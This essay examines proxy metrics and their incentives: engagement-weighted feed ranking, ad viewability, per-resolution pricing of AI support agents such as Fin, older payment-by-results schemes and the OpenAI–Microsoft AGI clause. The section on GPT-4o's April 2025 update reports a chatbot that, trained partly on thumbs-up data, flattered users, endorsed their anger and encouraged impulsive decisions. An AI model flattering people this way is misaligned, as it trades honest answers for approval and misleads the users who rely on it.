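The parking post scores much higher than the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Nearly two thirds of the post's score comes from the small chance of a comment, and the software gives an insulting comment as many points as a kind one of the same length.

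The probabilities come from data, but people have to choose the weights. According to CNN, Facebook put together the first version of the formula in just over a month. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that the extra points for emoji reactions favoured provocative posts, including ones that made people angry. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Facebook cut the weight of these reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020. Later that year, Facebook gave the angry face no points. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active on Facebook.

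In the example, removing the angry face would not have been enough to put the photo first. Even if every reaction to the parking post were angry, its score would drop only to 1.45, still almost twice the photo's. Facebook would also have to cut the weight of a comment below about seven likes.

Other companies use the same kind of formula. Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), this allowed outsiders to audit the system. The code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. It also had negative weights, so a predicted complaint about a post could cancel hundreds of predicted likes.

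Publishers soon noticed which posts the formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to attract readers. A publisher that depends on Facebook for its audience has good reason to produce more posts that start arguments.

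### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube had already replaced one measure of engagement with another. Its recommendation software was once designed to get as many views as possible, and a view began with a click. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that the number of views shot up, but people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing them. YouTube explained in 2012 that its system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with suggestive thumbnails.

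In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how long people would watch, and in October it extended the change to search. YouTube summed up its early results as "less clicking, more watching".

Suppose YouTube shows two videos to 1,000 people each. The first has a misleading thumbnail, so 100 people click but leave after 20 seconds on average. The second gets only 50 clicks, but those people stay for six minutes. The first video gets twice as many clicks, but the second gets 300 minutes of watch time compared with 33 for the first.

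Watch time is harder to inflate with tricks than clicks are, but it favours long videos over short ones that answer a question quickly, and a viewer who falls asleep during autoplay can add hours to the total. YouTube nevertheless set a company-wide goal in 2012 of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and met it with a few months to spare. Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's search and recommendations, describes the goal in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

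### Why companies already had these numbers

A platform can count clicks and minutes without asking users anything. The app sends each tap and pause to the company's servers, usually within seconds, so engineers can train a model on an enormous number of examples and compare two versions of a feed within days. Survey answers are scarcer because most people never fill in a survey.

The same numbers match what advertisers buy. Suppose a feed shows one advertisement a minute and charges $5 per thousand. If 100 million people each stay five minutes longer one day, the company shows 500 million more advertisements and earns another $2.5 million.

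Buyers and sellers of advertising need a unit they both accept. The basic unit is the impression, a single display of an advertisement. IAB Tech Lab and Media Rating Council's *Desktop Display Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2017) describes consistent and accurate measurement as critical to the internet's acceptance as a marketplace. For years, however, sellers could charge for an advertisement that loaded at the bottom of a page, even if nobody scrolled down to see it.

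The Media Rating Council, an American industry body that audits audience figures, defined a viewable impression in *MRC Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2014). At least half of the advertisement's pixels must be on the screen for at least one continuous second. Video needs two seconds, as ANA's *Media Rating Council Updates Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guidelines* explains. The IAB, a trade association for online advertising, called the change to viewable impressions a "shift in media currency".

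A contract can now state a price per thousand viewable impressions. At $5 per thousand, an advertisement that a site displays a million times costs $3,000 if 600,000 of those impressions are viewable. The industry's standard terms specify whose count decides the bill and what happens if the buyer's and seller's counts differ by more than 10 per cent. Firms that count impressions can submit their methods to an independent audit, and by 2015 the council had accredited 11 firms, according to the IAB (2015).

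Large buyers such as Unilever wanted a stricter test. Netimperative's *Ad viewability standards to get tougher?* (2017) reports that the council considered requiring every pixel to be visible. Even meeting that requirement would show only that somebody could have seen the advertisement. An IAB executive told AdExchanger that viewability "has nothing to do with how well an ad works".

Figures without an outside check have been less reliable. In 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos by 60 to 80 per cent for about two years, because it had left out views shorter than three seconds. It said it had not used the figure for billing, but it later paid $40 million to settle a lawsuit by advertisers and agreed to an audit by the council. Such audits protect advertisers but do not measure whether viewers were glad they had watched.

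### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied that question with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which set each tweet came from. The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary.

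| Participants' rating | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
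| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement-ranking algorithm did slightly better overall at choosing tweets that people wanted, but the political tweets it chose were angrier and people wanted them less. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the algorithm than without it.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. What people say they want is therefore a proxy too, and following it may leave them with less contact with their political opponents. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform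 might do better.

The ratings show how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, but not whether the effect lasts. When researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, people spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X in 2023 that may explain why. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. People had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards.

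*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, tested whether a feed can be improved without reducing engagement. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Five alternative rankings promoted constructive posts, reliable news or material likely to appeal to both parties. Together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but it would reverse about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States.

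Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X implies that its own ranking was not the best possible one for time spent. But people reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, especially the one that added news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the study could not show how publishers would respond if a platform changed everyone's feed.

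### The platforms' reply and other targets

Facebook says in its defence that it adopted the meaningful social interactions measure to move away from time spent. Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2018 that Facebook had cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. A spokeswoman told CNN that the new measure was not a "sea change", since the feed already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had based it on considerable research. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

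The company was less willing to give up engagement under the new measure. In 2020, staff proposed that it stop boosting posts that software predicted would spread through long chains of shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg did not want to apply the change broadly if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

Surveys are the most direct alternative. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time spent on a video with four or five stars as "valued" watch time. Too few viewers answer to rank every video this way, so YouTube trains a model to predict how the others would have rated them. This brings the measure closer to the aim, but errors in the model's predictions can now affect the ranking.

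A company can also measure whether people are still using the service months later. Facebook tested this by sending some users far fewer notifications. Their activity fell at first, but after about a year they were using the app more than before and were more satisfied. A company that had judged the experiment after two weeks would have abandoned a change that was good for it. Targeting long-term retention discourages tricks that only raise use briefly, but retention takes a long time to measure and counts users who want to stop and can't the same as satisfied ones.

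### Thumbs-up and the flattering chatbot

Chatbots also collect engagement data, including clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

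OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in detail. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The arithmetic is the same as in a feed. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has half the weight of the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, at 1.05 to 0.95. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.4 to 1.3, so training makes flattery more likely.

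OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the user trial and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial could hardly have shown whether the testers were right, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that had helped to cause the problem.

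OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's measure of success as whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than time spent or clicks. But OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are weak evidence of honest answers. According to Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, OpenAI's own tests before the April release found that people were more likely to come back each day to the flattering version.

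Commercial pressure on these targets has grown. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT (Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*). A month later the company announced that it would test advertisements. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that they will not influence answers and states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." By March 2026 OpenAI reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them (OpenAI's *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026)). Advertisers can have their impressions audited, but users have no comparable way to check what OpenAI trains its models to maximise.

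### Engagement targets in court

American courts began to examine these targets in 2026. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive. It awarded her $6 million. A New Mexico jury had decided against Meta in a separate case the day before (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

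The plaintiff's lawyers used Meta's own numerical goals as evidence. Press reports of Zuckerberg's testimony describe emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he aimed to raise time spent by more than 10 per cent, and a later document that projected a rise in daily Instagram use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had once given its teams goals for time spent but had stopped, and that the later figures were milestones rather than goals.

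Such documents show what a company wanted, but not that its design made anyone ill. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of addiction behind the verdicts. It also argues that treating the choice and order of posts as a product defect is a way around Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. This legal objection is stronger against claims about ranking, which is a decision about content, than against claims about features such as late-night notifications.

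A much larger case, which a group of states brought against Meta in federal court in 2023, ended without a verdict. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026 with claims that the company knew its products could hook children and lied about it (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the other terms, which include no notifications during school hours, limits on visible "like" counts and a "hard cap" on children's daily time.

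The cap requires Meta to limit time spent, which it could previously try to increase. Meta already has the data to enforce the cap, and a regulator could check the logs. It is harder to know which users are children, because a twelve-year-old who enters an adult's date of birth has no cap. The settlement therefore also requires "robust" age checks, but Meta cannot establish a user's age with certainty from its records of clicks and minutes.

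## Paying an AI agent for each resolved customer query

Several software companies now charge businesses for each customer query that their AI agent resolves, and use records of the chatbot's conversations to calculate the bill. Older customer-service software usually costs a fixed monthly fee for each employee who uses it. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23 per cent of companies building AI products charged for outcomes, up from 18 per cent six months earlier.

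Intercom, a San Francisco software company, popularised this pricing model with Fin, an agent it launched in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. The company has since renamed itself Fin, although its legal terms still use the old name. In June 2026 Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company for about $3.6 billion.

Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, explains the choice to charge per resolution in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an interview published by Stripe, the payments company that handles Intercom's billing. If Fin worked well, a business with 1,000 support staff might need only 200, so Intercom would earn less from a fee per employee as the product improved. With a fee per conversation, buyers would have had to pay for answers that might not work. Resolutions were also practical to use because Intercom had been tracking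 them long before Fin existed, according to Chargebee.

### What Fin counts as a resolution

In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher describes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer tells Fin that its answer was "satisfactory", and a reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough. In an assumed resolution, the customer gets an answer and leaves "without requesting further assistance". When Fin runs inside another company's support software, its published terms count 24 hours of silence after its last reply as an assumed resolution.

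| What happens | Charge to the business |
|---|---|
| The customer writes "That helped" | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves | $0.99 |
| The customer gets a useless answer and leaves in frustration | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person | Usually nothing |
| Fin notices frustration and fetches a person | Nothing |
| Fin asks a question and the customer never replies | Nothing |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the charge |

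A business can set Fin, Intercom's AI agent, to collect some details before it passes a customer to a member of staff. If the customer asks for a person but gives up when Fin requests the details, Intercom still counts a resolution, as Sher explains. On the same help page, Intercom also promises that a business will never pay when a customer explicitly asks for a human.

Intercom's own software classifies each conversation and reports the billable ones to Stripe, which adds them up for each buyer. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, calls this arrangement a referee on the payroll, because the company that certifies the result is also paid for it.

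Published descriptions of the price can mislead a buyer. Stripe introduces its interview by saying that businesses pay "only when a customer confirms the AI answer resolved their issue". Businesses also pay for resolutions that are assumed without the customer's confirmation, and these may be the larger group.

### From resolutions to outcomes

On March 12, 2026, Intercom changed the billing unit from a resolution to an "outcome". An outcome can be a resolution or a planned handoff, in which Fin follows a procedure the business has written and then passes the customer to a person. For example, Fin might collect the details of a disputed payment and leave the decision to a member of staff. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that the old unit did not count this work, although the business had asked for it.

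The argument is reasonable, but the new unit is harder to check. According to Intercom (2026), a handoff to a member of staff costs 99 cents if the instruction for it is part of a particular procedure, and nothing if it is part of the general rules for escalating conversations. The customer may notice no difference, so a buyer who wants to understand the bill has to know where each instruction is stored in the software. The charge also doesn't depend on whether the member of staff then solves the problem.

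Intercom also added two outcomes for sales. It charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a potential customer meets the criteria set by the business using Fin and routes that person accordingly, but only 99 cents when the person does not meet them. Intercom therefore earns about ten times as much from a generous judgement as from a strict one. A phone call counts as an ordinary outcome if the caller asks a question, receives at least one answer and the call then ends, which is a cruder test than the one for written conversations.

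### The bill for 10,000 conversations

Suppose Fin handles 10,000 written conversations in a month. In 3,000 of them, the customer confirms that the answer helped. In another 3,500 the customer leaves without a word, and a fifth of these people, 700, still have their problem. The remaining 3,500 conversations go to staff without charge. The bill is

(3,000 + 3,500) × $0.99 = $6,435.

If every confirmed answer was right, Fin solved 3,000 + 2,800 = 5,800 queries, so the business paid $6,435 / 5,800 = $1.11 per solved query. The 700 failures account for $693 of the bill.

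The number of confirmed cases is realistic. One Intercom customer reported a confirmed rate of close to 30 per cent in the forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*. Outlearn, a software company that compared sellers' definitions, found that conversations in its own sample most often ended with the customer silent after an answer. The share of silent customers who still have a problem is an assumption, and buyers need to know that number most. If one in twenty did, the price per solved query would be $1.02, and if one in two did, it would be $1.35.

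Charging only for confirmed cases would cut the bill to $2,970. Intercom would have to charge about $2.15 per confirmed case to earn the same amount, and would have a strong reason to pester customers to confirm.

Planned handoffs raise the bill without changing the number of queries that Fin solves. If 1,000 of the conversations passed to staff were handed off under a billable procedure, the business would owe another $990.

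### Refunds and random samples

Under the basic rule, Intercom earns 99 cents when a customer silently gives up and nothing when Fin hands the conversation to a person. Refunding the charge for reopened cases reduces that difference. Suppose 40 per cent of the 700 customers who gave up return to the same conversation and then get help from staff. Intercom would cancel 280 charges, and its average income from a silent failure would fall to 59 cents, still more than it earns from a handoff.

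The refund also depends on how customers come back. A participant in the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) pointed out that the deduction applies when a customer reopens the original conversation, but not when they telephone the next day or start a new chat. If Fin answers the new chat and the customer leaves again, the business can pay twice for one unsolved problem. A seller that wanted to avoid refunds could make old conversations hard to find. In May 2026 another forum user asked Intercom to report how often people make contact again after an assumed resolution. Intercom has marked the request, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), as released.

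Checking a random sample removes the seller's expected gain from silent failures. Suppose the contract requires an independent reviewer to check 400 of the 3,500 silent exits, and the seller must reduce the charge for all 3,500 by the share of the sample that failed. If 80 of the 400 failed, the reduction is 20 per cent of $3,465, or $693. A silent failure has about an 11 per cent chance of being sampled, but each one sampled reduces the charge by $8.66, so the expected loss equals the 99 cents the seller charged for it.

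| Billing rule | Bill | Price per solved query | Seller's average income from a silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All silent exits count | $6,435 | $1.11 | $0.99 |
| Refund if reopened (40% of failures) | $6,158 | $1.06 | $0.59 |
| Charge adjusted by random sample | $5,742 | $0.99 | $0 |
| Only confirmed cases count | $2,970 | $0.51 | $0 |

If a reviewer on $30 an hour needs four minutes for each conversation, reviewing a sample of 400 costs $800, which is more than the refund. A sample of 100 would cost $200, but the estimate could easily be eight percentage points too high or too low. Surveying all 3,500 customers is cheaper, but if only one in ten replies, the 350 answers may come mostly from people with strong feelings. Whoever runs the survey can also affect the result through its timing and wording.

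Intercom has an incentive to leave customers in silence, but that does not prove it does so. Its default settings bring in a person when Fin detects frustration, even though the company earns nothing from doing so, and a business that finds its customers unhappy can switch Fin off. Buyers have still complained. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a 2025 exchange with a customer who writes as bosbeest, Intercom admitted a mistake and said it was considering changes to how it measured resolutions. Assumed resolutions remained billable after the switch to outcomes.

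### How rival sellers define the unit

Zendesk, a competitor, waits longer and then adds a check. Under rules it introduced in May 2026, a language model reviews the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up and judges whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If so, the case counts as a "verified resolution" and uses up part of the buyer's paid allowance. Otherwise it counts as a "contained resolution", which is free. The buyer would therefore pay nothing when a customer receives a useless answer and doesn't reply, provided that the model detects the failure.

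The model can read only the text of the conversation, so it may count a query as resolved even if the agent promised a refund that never arrived. Zendesk also runs the check that determines its own revenue, which a lenient model would raise. A buyer would need to compare the model's decisions with those of human reviewers to find out whether it is lenient.

Zendesk's earlier rules show how much the wording matters. *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a version in which the model confirmed that the agent's response was "relevant", a much easier standard to meet than solving the problem. For some automatic email replies, Zendesk counted a resolution if the customer clicked on a suggested article and nobody added a reply within 72 hours.

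O'Reilly expects the industry to move towards such checks. She told Stripe that Intercom used "basic rules" to decide whether a resolution was successful, and that AI would soon judge whether customers got what they needed. An AI judge trained on past conversations would still leave the conflict of interest in place unless the buyer or a third party helped decide how strict it should be.

### Why contracts count silence instead of satisfaction

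A business wants its customers to receive satisfactory answers, so it could write that into the contract. Lawyers call a term like "satisfactory" a standard, because somebody has to judge afterwards whether the facts meet it. "No reply for 24 hours" is a rule, because the parties have agreed in advance which facts matter.

The law professors Robert Scott and George Triantis analysed this choice in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). A precise rule costs more to write, because the parties must foresee the likely cases and agree on how to treat each one. A vague standard costs less to write but more to enforce, because the parties must find evidence and persuade a court. Scott and Triantis argue that parties should compare the total cost of each, allowing for how likely a dispute is. They add that a standard can be preferable in some contracts because a court decides with hindsight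 and can consider events that nobody foresaw. In their view, verifiability depends partly on how the contract is designed, since the parties can change what they will have to prove and who has to prove it.

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, showed in 1992 that the choice between a rule and a standard also depends on how often it will be applied. Suppose a detailed rule costs $50,000 to draft and almost nothing to apply, while a standard costs $5,000 to draft and $2 each time somebody reviews a conversation. The rule becomes cheaper after 22,500 conversations. Fin resolves more than two million a month, so it would reach that number in about eight hours. Each review would also cost twice as much as the resolution being checked.

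A standard can suit an event that happens only once per buyer, such as Intercom's offer to refund new customers who are not "100% satisfied" in the first 90 days. When American courts interpret such clauses, they usually ask, where they can, whether a reasonable person in the buyer's position would be satisfied. For matters of taste, they ask only whether the buyer is honestly dissatisfied. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) is close to the honesty test, because the company promises to ask no questions but reserves the right to refuse a request made in bad faith. Intercom also adds rules to the standard, requiring the buyer to have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations and capping the refund at $1 million.

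Under a separate guarantee, Intercom promises to pay very large customers $1 million if Fin's resolution rate is below 65 per cent. In the example above, Fin solves only 58 per cent of queries but has a resolution rate of exactly 65 per cent, so a very large customer with the same proportions would receive nothing.

### Clauses that make the count enforceable

A buyer who doubts a bill first needs the records behind it. Intercom lets businesses open each conversation that produced a charge, and Zendesk shows the type of resolution on every support ticket, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*. These businesses have better access than many advertisers have had because they can read the same text that the seller used, though they can't see why a customer stopped replying.

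An audit clause goes further by letting the payer or an independent accountant inspect the other side's records and methods. Licensing contracts often contain one, and commonly make the party that miscounted pay for the audit if the error exceeds a threshold such as 5 per cent. The section on fees in Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) gives buyers no such right, though a large buyer may negotiate one. The terms also forbid buyers from publishing information about the service's performance, which makes it harder for them to compare results.

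Even a thorough audit would not help the business in the example. An auditor who applied Intercom's definition would count all 700 failures as resolved, because each of those customers received an answer and left. The business therefore has to negotiate a better definition or a sampling clause before signing.

Many service contracts also set a dispute window, perhaps 60 days after each invoice. The buyer pays the part it accepts and refers the disputed part to a manager, then to an expert or arbitrator. After the window closes, the count is final, so the seller can close its accounts. Intercom's standard terms require payment within 30 days and make fees non-refundable unless the terms provide otherwise. They also include a warranty that the service will work broadly as its documentation describes, and the buyer has 30 days to complain after noticing a fault. A buyer might use this warranty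 to challenge a miscount, but the main remedy is that Intercom tries to fix the fault.

A service credit is an agreed reduction in the bill when the seller misses a stated level of service, such as 10 per cent off a month's fee if the system is unavailable for too long. The buyer does not have to prove how much the failure cost. Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) sets a target of 99.8 per cent availability, which allows about 86 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. It offers no credits, but if Intercom misses the target two months in a row, the buyer may cancel the affected service and recover fees paid in advance.

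The availability target also has little to do with resolving queries, because Fin meets it whenever it "can generate text responses", even wrong ones. Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* warn that Fin's output may contain material inaccuracies and give no warranty for it. They also state that no service level agreement applies to AI products, and that these terms override the main agreement where the two conflict. To rely on the availability target, a buyer would have to persuade Intercom, or an arbitrator, that it applies.

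### Easy cases in older payment-by-results schemes

Governments paid for results long before software companies did. Their experience shows that when every success earns the same amount but some are much harder to achieve, a contractor can pick people who need little help (creaming) or neglect those who need a great deal (parking).

Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid contractors mainly for getting unemployed people into lasting jobs. The government expected contractors to favour the people who were easiest to place (creaming) and neglect the hardest (parking), so it offered more for harder groups. It offered up to about £13,700 for some people who had long been too ill to work, and about £3,800 for a young jobseeker. These prices were not high enough to prevent creaming and parking. In 2014 the National Audit Office reported that contractors planned to spend less than half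 as much on each hard-to-help person as they had proposed in their bids.

A US job-training programme under a 1982 law had similar trouble. It rewarded local agencies partly for the share of trainees who had jobs when they left. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies timed their records of trainees leaving to improve their figures, and that this made the training less effective. Yujing Shen found that Maine's treatment centres for drug and alcohol users took fewer of the most severe cases after the state tied their funding to performance.

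People do not always follow their incentives. James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber studied admissions at a training centre in Texas and found that staff tended to favour the applicants with the worst prospects, although this hurt the centre's results. A software agent has no sympathy to make it favour difficult cases, so its developer would have to build in that preference.

Fin cannot turn customers away, and the business decides which queries it receives, so creaming (picking the easiest cases) is less of a danger than in job training. The buyer also wants Fin to pass hard queries to a person, as long as it does so quickly. The flat price still gives the seller most reason to improve Fin on common, simple questions. O'Reilly accepts that explaining a refund policy and fixing a complex technical fault are worth different amounts, and expects prices to reflect this.

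An advertised success rate is easier to raise through selection, because the seller can decide which queries to include. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns buyers that resolving 85 per cent of password resets is different from resolving 65 per cent of all queries. Suppose an agent resolves 90 per cent of 4,000 password resets, 60 per cent of 3,000 ordinary queries and 20 per cent of 3,000 hard ones. Its overall rate is 60 per cent, but leaving out the hard queries raises it to 77 per cent.

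Some guarantees depend on which queries count. Richpanel's *50% Resolution Guarantee* offers a refund if its agents resolve less than half of "eligible conversations" in the first 30 days. Fini (2024) promises to resolve 90 per cent of "eligible queries" and adds a test of customer satisfaction. A buyer needs to know how each company defines "eligible" to compare the percentages.

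## The contract clause that had to define artificial general intelligence

For nearly seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft included a condition that some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whether OpenAI had achieved AGI was much harder to judge than whether a chatbot has resolved a customer's query. The companies changed how they would decide this, then dropped the condition in April 2026.

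### From human performance to profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit to build AGI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* explains that Microsoft got access to OpenAI's technology, but exclusive rights would return to OpenAI once it achieved AGI.

OpenAI's public charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company's board was to decide when it had achieved AGI. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract's definition is almost word for word the one in the charter.

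The next version is known only from press reports. In December 2024 The Information described a 2023 agreement, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an extra condition, so the systems would still have to outperform humans.

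A Microsoft memo from January 2023 suggests where such a figure might come from. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reports that the memo put Microsoft's target return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. The target would rise with inflation, and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. The 20 per cent increase alone would double the target in just under four years. If the AGI threshold was tied to the same target, it would have kept rising too.

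### From an expert panel to fixed dates

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of a new agreement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters puts the share at about 20 per cent.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
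- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, but it could use the models and products through 2032 in any case.

In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed. They did not publish the definition.

OpenAI and Microsoft signed another amendment two months later. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* states that OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both read the new wording as the end of the AGI condition.

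### The four versions as targets

The table applies the four tests for a usable target to each version.

| Version | Can someone compute it cheaply and soon? | Can people compare it across systems? | Can an outsider check it? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most valuable work (2019) | No | Only with an agreed list of work | No | Microsoft loses exclusive rights |
| Can generate about $100 billion in profit (2023, reported) | Only with a forecast | It compares businesses | Past profit yes, future profit no | AGI can count as achieved |
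| A panel verifies AGI (2025) | No | Only with published criteria | The decision yes, its basis no | Revenue share and research rights end |
| Fixed dates (2026) | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | Payments end after 2030, licence after 2032 |

The 2019 wording is the closest to what people usually mean by AGI, but nobody could prove to a court that a system met it. Reuters asks how anyone could test a system's performance at work before employers use it, and how to value many jobs. The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy pays $60 billion for office work and $40 billion for manual work, but manual work takes up 60 per cent of the hours. A program that is better than people at all the office work and none of the manual work outperforms them at 60 per cent of the work by value, but only 40 per cent by time. "Economically valuable" suggests counting by value, but the contract's definition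 does not specify which measure to use.

The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft also disagreed about what would count as AGI. Altman said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed such claims as "benchmark hacking". His test was whether the world economy was growing by 10 per cent a year.

Accountants can measure profit, although the figure depends on estimates, as in the AI-run shops. But profit shows how well a business is doing, not how capable its model is. A company could make $100 billion from advertising with an ordinary model, or give away a brilliant one and make nothing. The phrase "ability to generate" also allows OpenAI to reach the threshold before it has earned the money, so somebody has to make a forecast. If a new system brings in $5 billion of profit in its first year and profits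 grow by 50 per cent a year, the total passes $100 billion in the sixth year. At 10 per cent growth, it takes until the twelfth. An auditor can confirm the first year's profit but not which growth rate the forecast should use.

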